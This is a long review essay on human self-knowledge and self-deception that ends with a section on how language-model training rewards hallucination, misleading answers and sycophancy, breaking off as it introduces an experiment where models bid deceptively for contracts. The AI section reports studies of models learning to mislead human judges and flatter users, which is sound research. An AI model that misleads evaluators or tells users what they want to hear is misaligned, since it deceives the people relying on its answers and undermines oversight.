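In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) propose that people monitor their thinking with two systems. One controls thought within an individual, as when a rat uses its confidence to decide how long to wait. The other produces estimates that people can share, which helps groups to coordinate and to build on earlier generations' knowledge. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who helped to develop this account, has since argued in *Knowing Ourselves Together* that people learn the shareable kind partly from others. For example, a child who says she is sure where a toy is and then fails to find it may be told that she only thought she knew. After many such corrections, she could learn which of her feelings to call "sure", much as she learns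 which colours to call "blue".

If this is right, people who grow up with different ways of talking about their minds should differ in how well they judge their own accuracy, and teaching should improve that judgement. Some researchers make the related claim that people can improve on earlier generations' techniques because they use explicit metacognition to decide when to copy someone else. If so, people should copy less well when another task occupies their attention, but *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* found little sign of this.

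### Giving reasons to others

Besides reporting how confident they are, people explain why they did things. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to justify themselves, persuade others and judge other people's arguments. If they are right, a reason has to convince a listener, whether or not it describes what led to the decision.

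Their theory explains why people look mostly for arguments on their own side. This habit would be a defect in someone thinking alone, but it suits an advocate whose listeners will look for the weak points. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the deception rejected the argument.

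These results fit the theory but don't establish what reasoning evolved for, since discussion would also help people who had evolved to reason alone but were careless about checking their own conclusions. The theory does suggest that listeners can do much more to keep reports of confidence accurate than reports of reasons. If someone says he is 90% sure that a shop is open, his friend will find out whether it is when they get there, but she may never learn whether he really chose the shop for its bread, as he says.

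### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, no shopper mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what makes someone like a thing. These theories are sometimes correct, and an observer could use them too.

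Critics thought this conclusion went too far. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review selective and argued that participants may have answered as they thought the experimenters expected. It also objected to using the similarity between participants' and observers' explanations as evidence. If a man says he is drinking water because he is thirsty, anyone watching would guess the same, but this doesn't show that he too is guessing. Similarly, a shopper who examined the stockings from left to right might really have felt that the last pair was the softest, in which case she was wrong only about what caused the feeling.

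### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody had turned Nisbett and Wilson's famous article into a research programme. Their remedy was an experiment they had reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed 120 people pairs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other picture.

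People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that 70% were still undetected by the end of the original experiment, and that some people justified their choice by citing features found only on the face they hadn't chosen. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar result from a computerised version in Singapore, where people noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. Their preferences also shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen, but the shift did not last for days or weeks.

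People might also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a screen. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, and they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. They knew what they had chosen even though their explanations were false.

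The result was less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the original experiment. The 23 participants in this version later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. But they also picked out just 53% of the swaps they had mentioned, so they had forgotten many. They wrongly picked out 9% of pairs in which nothing had been swapped. If they were as likely to remember a swap they noticed silently as one they mentioned, these figures imply that they had noticed nearly half of the swaps they had not mentioned.

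Grassi and colleagues also measured pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when people didn't mention the swap. This shows that the brain registered something odd, but not that the person was aware of it. The researchers call their evidence of silent detection conclusive, which seems fair for the colour photographs but too strong for the faces. They acknowledge that people may react differently to a card trick, because they have less reason to suspect a card in their hand than to suspect a computer. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out a fear of speaking up.

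People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. Participants seem to have inferred their choice partly from how they had moved.

### Interpreting oneself

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people evolved an ability to interpret the minds of others and use the same ability to interpret their own. He accepts that people have direct access to their sensations, mental images and inner speech, but thinks they have to infer their beliefs and decisions from these and from their behaviour. In his view, people usually know themselves better than others do because they have more evidence, and they infer so quickly that it feels like looking inward.

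Carruthers draws on studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. In one case, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, and the patient got up. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the word. When they asked where he was going, he said he wanted to fetch a Coke, and he seemed as sincere as anyone explaining an ordinary action.

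Defenders of direct access reply that such mistakes show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a separate mechanism that detects a belief and produces the thought that one has it. They point to autistic people who have difficulty inferring what others believe but seem able to report their own thoughts. Carruthers disputes this evidence. He also argues that if people had two ways of knowing their minds, they should be able to tell whether they were detecting a thought or inferring it, and the patient apparently could not.

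This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a direct route could be reliable without any distinctive feeling accompanying it. The animal experiments don't settle the matter either. Carruthers thinks a monkey could decline a test because the prospect makes it anxious, without thinking about its own memory. Both sides can accept that the shoppers were guessing about the causes of their choices. They still disagree about how people know simpler things, such as what they believe or have just decided.

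### Costly errors and feedback

People and animals seem to know themselves best where mistakes do them harm and they find out when they are wrong. Hampton's monkeys lost food when they misjudged their memories, and they learned the result of every test they took. Shoppers lose nothing by misunderstanding why they liked some stockings, and nobody corrects them. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were well calibrated, meaning that it rained on about 70% of the occasions when they gave a 70% chance. However, forecasters may judge their accuracy from past records and not by introspection.

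The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more changes when missing them matters more. In work that Grassi and colleagues cite, children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people noticed nearly all the changes researchers made to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams. But familiar chocolates are also easier to tell apart than unfamiliar faces. To test the effect of motivation alone, Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a raffle for €50 vouchers, which made no clear difference. Both groups were already highly motivated, so this was a weak test. The experiment on self-relevance in children and adolescents also found no effect.

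Two experiments tested whether feedback helps people judge how likely they are to be right. In 2019 Jason Carpenter and colleagues rewarded people for accurate judgements over several sessions and reported that their judgements improved. Martin Rouy and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment after correcting two flaws, including the lack of rewards in the first session, and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. A few sessions of feedback may be too little to change a skill that people have practised since childhood.

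It is also unclear whether costs and feedback explain why self-knowledge evolved. The monkeys were trained for a long time, so their success shows what they can learn when accurate self-monitoring is rewarded, but not what their ancestors gained from it. Hampton (2019) still listed the conditions under which metacognition evolves as a question for future research.

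## Whether selection favours self-deception

Accurate self-knowledge helps people make their own decisions, but it may hinder them when they try to convince someone else. A cheat who sincerely believes he will keep his word has no lie to conceal. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that natural selection has favoured self-deception in people because it helps them deceive others.

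### Trivers's argument

Animals can gain by deceiving one another, so selection favours those that detect deception. Once others detect lies well, a liar risks being punished or losing their trust. A person who knows he is lying may give himself away by sounding nervous or by pausing to work out his story. Someone who believes the same falsehood gives fewer of these signs, because he has no reason to be nervous and nothing to invent. Selection should therefore favour people who sometimes deceive themselves.

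Suppose a successful deception raises someone's payoff by 1 and a detected one lowers it by 1. If listeners catch a conscious liar 30% of the time, his average payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If they catch someone who believes the falsehood only 10% of the time, his average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Believing the falsehood therefore adds 0.4, which is a net gain if the belief does less harm than that through his own decisions. In general, the benefit before subtracting this harm is the reduction in the chance of being caught, multiplied by the sum of the gain from success and the loss from detection.

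In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) claim that self-deception has two benefits besides reducing the signs of lying. Self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping a lie and the truth apart, and they may receive a milder punishment if someone discovers the deception. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than is warranted, which brings social advantages. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers propose that the mind keeps some information separate. For example, someone might have an unconscious memory of an event that contradicts their conscious one.

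Conscious liars seem to show signs of lying. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, put 75 adults in groups of five and had them take turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on topics such as animal testing. Each speaker read on a screen whether to give their real opinion or a false one, and the others judged whether it was true. The best liars and the best judges could win £50. Speakers hesitated for an average of 5.5 seconds before a lie and 4.1 seconds before a true statement, and they reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when they lied.

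But the listeners made little use of these signs. They were right 51.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. This is a problem for Trivers, because self-deception can protect a liar only from listeners who would otherwise have caught him. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, people disbelieved lies only eight percentage points more often than truths. If believing a falsehood made someone exactly as convincing as a person telling the truth, it would be worth only 0.16 with the payoffs used above, instead of 0.4. Friends and relatives may be better at detecting lies than strangers in a laboratory, in which case self-deception would be worth more.

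Selection could also have removed the signs of lying directly, by giving liars steadier voices and quicker answers. Trivers's argument therefore depends on signs that are hard to remove. A pause might be one, if inventing a story takes longer than remembering one. Wright and colleagues found that speakers whose lies were hard to spot were also those whose hesitation increased less when they lied, so some people may be able to hide the signs of lying without deceiving themselves.

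The evidence that self-deception saves mental effort is weak. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave 83 students general-knowledge tests. One group saw the answers during a practice test and then predicted high scores for a second test without answers, which the researchers counted as self-deception. Another group could see the answers throughout and marked their own papers, after the researcher had promised not to check them. On a questionnaire about effort, this second group averaged 62, compared with 34 for the first group and 29 for a control group. But marking a paper could have taken more effort than predicting a score, even if nobody cheated. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 11.3 for the statistic that compares the groups, but the averages and spread of the scores imply a value of about 105.

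People plausibly punish self-deceivers less harshly than liars, since they usually forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. But a self-deceiver benefits from this only if his accusers believe he was sincere.

### Overconfidence that fools nobody else

False beliefs about oneself might also spread without deceiving anyone else. In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. Each claims the prize if he thinks he is stronger, but he can misjudge his rival's strength. An overconfident individual also overestimates his own strength.

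Suppose everyone's estimate of a rival is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability, and one man starts to overestimate himself by one point. He now claims some prizes he used to leave alone. In some of these cases he is almost 10 points stronger than his rival but has overestimated him. The rival claims the prize half the time and loses the fight whenever he does, so the overconfident man gains r − c/2 on average. In the other cases he is just over 10 points weaker but has underestimated his rival. The rival always claims the prize and wins the fight, so the overconfident man loses c.

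These two situations are about equally common, so a little overconfidence helps on average when r − c/2 is larger than c, that is, when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times what each rival loses by fighting. If the prize is worth 3 and each rival loses 1 by fighting, an overconfident individual gains 2.5 in the good case and loses 1 in the bad one. If the prize is worth only 1, he gains 0.5 and loses 1. The benefit also depends on uncertainty, because if everyone could judge their rivals exactly, overconfidence would lead only to fights that the overconfident were sure to lose. Johnson and Fowler found that populations tend to become overconfident when the prize is large enough compared with the losses from fighting, and that accurate self-assessment is stable only under limited conditions.

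In this model, rivals respond to each other's apparent strength, not their confidence. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) added bluffing, so that individuals could mislead their rivals as well as themselves. Each individual in their model competes with its neighbours, and overconfidence and bluffing evolved together. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and we can't tell which is right by showing that people are overconfident.

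Johnson and Fowler's model is better evidence that selection favours bold behaviour than that it favours false beliefs. Its individuals have to follow the rule "claim if you think you are stronger". An individual who judged itself accurately, but claimed the prize whenever it thought it was at most one point weaker, would make the same choices as an overconfident one and do equally well.

### Which false beliefs are adaptive

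This distinction is central to *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), in which the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether natural selection ever favours a false belief for its own sake. They set aside beliefs caused by a breakdown, such as a brain-damaged patient's belief that his reflection is a stranger following him, and errors that a healthy mind makes because its information or design is limited. They counted a false belief only if its content was regularly useful in the evolutionary past and a cautious or bold rule of action could not explain the same behaviour.

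Many familiar examples fail this test. Selection favours animals that avoid doubtful food, just as it favours meerkats that run from doubtful alarms, because eating poison or ignoring a real predator could be fatal. But an animal can avoid a food without believing that it is poisonous, just as people look both ways before crossing an empty road because a car might be coming, without believing that one is.

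McKay and Dennett argue that a delusion can be comforting without being favoured by selection, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this need not make anyone happier. They describe a musician who was left quadriplegic by a car accident and believed that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had cut off contact and begun another relationship. The doctor who reported the case thought the delusion protected the musician from despair. However, the musician also had severe head injuries, which could have caused the delusion without any protective purpose.

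Of the candidates they consider, McKay and Dennett accept only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself and one's future. They think these beliefs can be useful in themselves, for example by helping people stay healthy. Wilson and Lynn (2010) agreed that useful false beliefs are common but thought positive illusions were a weak example. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose account of biological function McKay and Dennett rely on, doubted that positive illusions meet their criteria. Their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), reports that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for adaptive false beliefs, while others thought such beliefs obviously exist.

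Trivers's theory has an answer to the objection about rules of action. A man can claim a prize boldly without believing that he is strong, but he may not be able to look and sound as if he believes it. If confidence is hard to fake, the belief can make him convincing in a way that a rule of action cannot. Experiments can test whether real confidence persuades better than pretended confidence.

### Ratings by classmates

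Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students in 12 tutorial groups at two London universities. Nearly all had known nobody in their group before starting university. After their first tutorial, the students privately predicted the grade and rank they and each classmate would get for the next assignment, and received £1 for every prediction that was exactly right. Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as a student's own prediction minus the actual result, and deception of others as the classmates' median prediction minus the actual result.

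Students who overrated themselves tended to be overrated by their classmates too. After controlling for actual results, the correlation between self-ratings and classmates' ratings was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. About six weeks later, when the students knew each other better, it was 0.40 for grades and 0.47 for ranks. Self-ratings therefore accounted for between 10% and 22% of the remaining variation in classmates' ratings.

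Lamba and Nityananda point out that the students never saw their classmates' predictions, so these could not have shaped their views of themselves. But a student and his classmates could have relied on the same misleading evidence. If he speaks fluently in tutorials but writes poor essays, everyone, including him, may overestimate his next grade. After the first tutorial, neither students' predictions of their own grades nor their classmates' predictions were clearly related to the actual grades, so they had little reliable evidence.

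Classmates also underrated the students who underrated themselves. This fits the idea that people adopt one another's opinions, but being underrated would rarely benefit the student. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that looking weak might sometimes help someone avoid a conflict or extra work. As Wright and colleagues note, the study also involved no lying. A student who overrates himself may be mistaken without having hidden anything from himself.

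### Self-deceivers who lie on command

Wright and colleagues' own experiment did involve lying. Participants first filled in a questionnaire that measures self-deception by asking how they see themselves. Those with higher scores were less credible overall, whether they were lying or telling the truth, with a correlation of about 0.26. They also felt less confident when they lied. The scores were not significantly related to how well listeners could tell a person's lies from their truths.

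This contradicts the idea that self-deceivers are generally more convincing, but it is a poor test of Trivers's main claim. The participants had just read an instruction to lie, so they knew which statements were false and had no time to come to believe them. Trivers's theory predicts an advantage for someone who believes the specific falsehood he is telling, and a man who thinks too well of himself may still be nervous when he lies about nuclear power. The result could also be a fluke. Wright and colleagues compared five personality measures with four measures of performance, and only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, when one would be expected by chance.

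### Experiments that change what people believe

A better test is to give people a reason to persuade others and measure whether their own beliefs change. In 2017 Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel reported an experiment in which 306 people wrote speeches about a fictional man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable and others unlikeable, with a bonus for being persuasive. To learn about him, they watched short videos of his good and bad behaviour and could stop at any time. People who had to praise Mark stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first. They also came to like him more, and those who liked him more wrote speeches that others found more convincing.

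The experiment shows how a person can acquire a useful belief without seeing the evidence against it. But someone who has enough material for a speech might stop watching to save time. He would then like Mark because he had seen mostly good behaviour, without deceiving himself.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, studied beliefs about oneself and had better controls. Their 2017 working paper describes the design. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four, and half of them then learned that they would soon meet interviewers face to face. They would earn €15 if a randomly chosen interviewer ranked them in the top two of their group. The others, who later acted as the interviewers, did not yet know about this stage. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, and reporting their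 true belief gave them the best chance of winning €3.

People who expected to be interviewed gave significantly higher estimates than the others. In an early draft based on fewer sessions, Schwardmann and van der Weele described them as 50% more overconfident. Half of all participants are in the top two, so a group's overconfidence is its average estimate minus 50%. If the others had averaged 60%, for example, people who were 50% more overconfident would average 65%. The effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help them in the interview. The researchers found no sign that people inflated their beliefs out of wishful thinking or to feel less guilty about lying.

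To find out whether confidence is persuasive, the researchers randomly varied how confident interviewees were. Each interviewee first saw a ball drawn from an urn. The urn held 15 black balls and five red ones if the person was in the top two, and five black and 15 red otherwise. Someone who had thought he had a 50% chance of being in the top two should raise his estimate to 75% after seeing a black ball and lower it to 25% after seeing a red one. Luck could therefore make two people who had done equally well enter their interviews with very different levels of confidence.

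More confident people received better ratings from the interviewers, who earned money by rating them accurately, partly because they claimed to have done better. But their confidence still made a difference after the researchers controlled for those claims, which suggests that interviewers also responded to how the interviewees looked and sounded. This is the best evidence for Trivers's view that people are more persuasive when they believe what they say. It doesn't depend on whether interviewers can detect lies, since a confident manner can win people over even if they never suspect anyone of lying.

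The private estimates are weaker evidence that people changed their minds. If the draw in the €3 reward scheme made every probability equally likely, someone who overstated their belief by ten percentage points lost only about 1.5 cents on average. People preparing for an interview may have already been rehearsing their claims when they filled in the confidential form, knowing that a small exaggeration would hardly affect their earnings.

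Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) later found both effects again. Their participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that brought them more positive feedback. Von Hippel co-wrote the paper, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. The comparison group also had the goal of being accurate, so the difference between the groups could arise partly because that goal made people more modest. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this problem by giving their comparison group no such goal.

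### Hidden truths and bad decisions

These experiments give clearer evidence that people hold inflated beliefs than that they unconsciously know the truth. On a strict definition, self-deceivers still hold the accurate belief but are not conscious of it. People who have just taken an intelligence test don't know how they compare with three strangers, so they may only have resolved their uncertainty in their own favour. Trivers's argument doesn't depend on an unconscious accurate belief, because a false belief can persuade others with or without one. But whether self-deceivers keep the accurate belief does affect how much harm self-deception does.

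A person who believes his own exaggerations will also act on them when nobody is watching. In the earlier example, a monkey that was always sure it remembered would average 0.70 instead of 0.75. Selection would favour this overconfidence only if looking sure gained the monkey more than 0.05 from others. People can lose much more from overconfidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite evidence that overconfident traders lose money and that overconfident chief executives make more mergers that destroy value.

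Self-deception might also make people easier to fool. In the first week of Lamba and Nityananda's study, students who overrated their own grades also tended to overrate their classmates' grades, with a correlation of 0.30. But the study found no such correlation for ranks, and the one for grades had disappeared by the sixth week.

A self-deceiver who could still use the truth in private decisions would avoid many of these losses. But he would be more likely to give himself away, because a belief that guides his choices could also affect his face and voice. Selection would have to produce a mind that used the truth only in private, which is much harder than producing one that is merely too optimistic.

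Researchers could look for such a hidden truth by offering a large reward for accuracy once the persuasion is over. If people quickly returned to realistic estimates without any new information, they had probably kept the truth or had only been exaggerating. A similar check worked in the choice-blindness experiments, where participants could often identify the swaps afterwards. To distinguish self-deception from ordinary exaggeration, researchers would also need evidence that people sincerely believed their higher estimates at the time.

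## Training that rewards answers, approval or winning

Paying people for accurate estimates reveals what they believe only if they earn the most by reporting their beliefs truthfully. The same is true of rewards in training, and the usual ones often don't meet this condition. Developers reward language models for correct answers, for answers that people like, or for beating a competitor, and each of these rewards can favour a misleading answer.

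### False answers that nobody rewarded

Some false answers come from pre-training, before any of these rewards apply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce plausible falsehoods like these, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text were true.

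Pre-training penalises a network for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that texts about obscure people's birthdays give a date 90% of the time and otherwise say that the date is unknown. If a particular person's birthday was not in the training data, a network that matches this pattern splits the 90% evenly, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 0.9/365, and gives "unknown" a probability of 10%. Its average penalty is 5.63. If it instead gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, its average penalty rises to 7.39. Pre-training therefore favours the network that names a date 90% of the time, although the date is nearly always wrong.

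Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid, as they would occur in the training text, and half are random errors. The network accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If it misjudges a fraction m of the list, the share of errors in its own writing is at least

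2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the network's own writing and the training text contain statements above the threshold.

In the birthday example, E is 364 and V is 2, because the right date and "unknown" are both valid. The network gives every date slightly less than 1/364, so it rejects even the right date. It misjudges 90% of the valid statements, or 45% of the list. Its δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 89.5%, and the actual rate is 89.8%. The cautious network has an error rate of only 10%, but its δ is 0.8. A large δ is unlikely to remain after pre-training, because the network could reduce its penalty just by scaling its higher probabilities up or down.

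The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many the network has never seen, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find more that are new to him. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the network to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem allows for bad luck in the sample, so with ten million birthdays and perfect calibration it guarantees an error rate of at least about 15%. The theorem applies only to facts that follow no pattern, since a network can work out a sum it has never seen.

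False answers are not inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can decline to answer when they are uncertain. Whether they learn to decline depends on how post-training and testing score them.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore averages 0.6 points by answering and gets nothing by abstaining. Even with a 1% chance of being right, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

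Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the instructions. If an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t:

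| Points lost for an error | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Above 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Above 90% |

The grading method can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores slightly higher if only correct answers earn points. If each error also loses one point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

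The comparison also shows that developers can teach a model to abstain even when most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues identify this incentive but do not measure how much hallucination it causes. They think it matters because developers want good results on the best-known tests, and that adding a few tests for hallucination would therefore not change much. *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

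Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that score well, can make a model worse at estimating its own accuracy. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of less than one percentage point before this stage and about seven points afterwards. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities because its penalty depends on them, whereas a right-or-wrong reward depends only on the answer.

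### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers could instead ask for a probability and score it, but some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and loses points equal to the distance between its stated confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reporting 60% loses 0.48 points on average, but reporting 100% loses only 0.40.

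Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the true chance of being right is p, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report q, and it is zero when q equals the true probability p. If p is 60%, an honest report of 60% loses 0.24 on average, a report of 90% loses 0.33 and a report of 100% loses 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average loss.

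If the Brier score is the only training reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer. A model then does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct and reporting its true confidence, p, which earns it p² points on average.

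The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several passages. Ordinary right-or-wrong training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same, at about 62%. The gap shrank less on kinds of questions not used in training.

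A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence in every answer. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be about 0.24. The trained model scored about 0.21, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only modestly.

A simpler reward also works to some extent. Wei and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. They reported 29% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning. These experiments support Kalai's explanation better than the survey of tests does, because the researchers changed the reward and the models' honesty about uncertainty changed with it. But the methods need an answer key, and many of the questions people ask chatbots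 don't have one.

### Approval from people who cannot check

Without an answer key, people or other models have to judge the answers, and a wrong answer can score as well as a right one if it convinces them. Suppose judges approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time wins approval for 74% of its answers. It can raise this to 78% either by being right 70% of the time or by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that judges approve 60% of them. The two improvements earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

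Wen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models' answers more convincing but not more accurate. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

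The result is now in some doubt. Aaryan Chandna and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment and reported in 2025 that errors in the code could explain much of the result. The errors cut off text that the models and the automatic judges needed, and a judge that cannot see the relevant passage can rely on little except how convincing an answer sounds. The experiment may therefore still show what happens when judges can't check answers, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which judges can check many of them.

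### Agreeing with the user

The best-documented effect of rewarding approval is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models questions along with a description of the user that included the user's opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's opinion more than 90% of the time. Models that had only been pre-trained were about as sycophantic, so the habit does not come only from rewards. People often agree with each other in writing, and a network trained to imitate that writing will learn to agree as well.

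Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that approval can reinforce sycophancy. When people compared two answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which one they preferred. People and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an assistant of the time, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

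In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode was somewhat like an experiment, because a known change in the reward was followed by a change in behaviour, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated.

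Developers have since reduced the most obvious flattery. OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Sycophancy is still common on harder tests. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best of the models tested but still produced a "proof" of a false theorem 29% of the time. It may sometimes have failed to notice the error, since flaws in advanced mathematics are hard to find.

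Sycophancy is also hard to measure when users push back, because changing an answer is sometimes right. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) counted 58% of cases as sycophantic, but in about three-quarters of these the model had switched to a correct answer. It replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 15% of all cases.

Users' own preferences may work against honest personal advice. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

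OpenAI quickly removed a flattering model because many users found it ridiculous. But if users enjoy milder flattery and don't see it as a fault, a company that keeps the versions they like best will keep the flattery too. This possibility complicates Boudry and Friederich's view that people will breed deceit out of AI systems as they bred aggression out of dogs.

### Winning a contract

Competition can reward deception more directly. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) made language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

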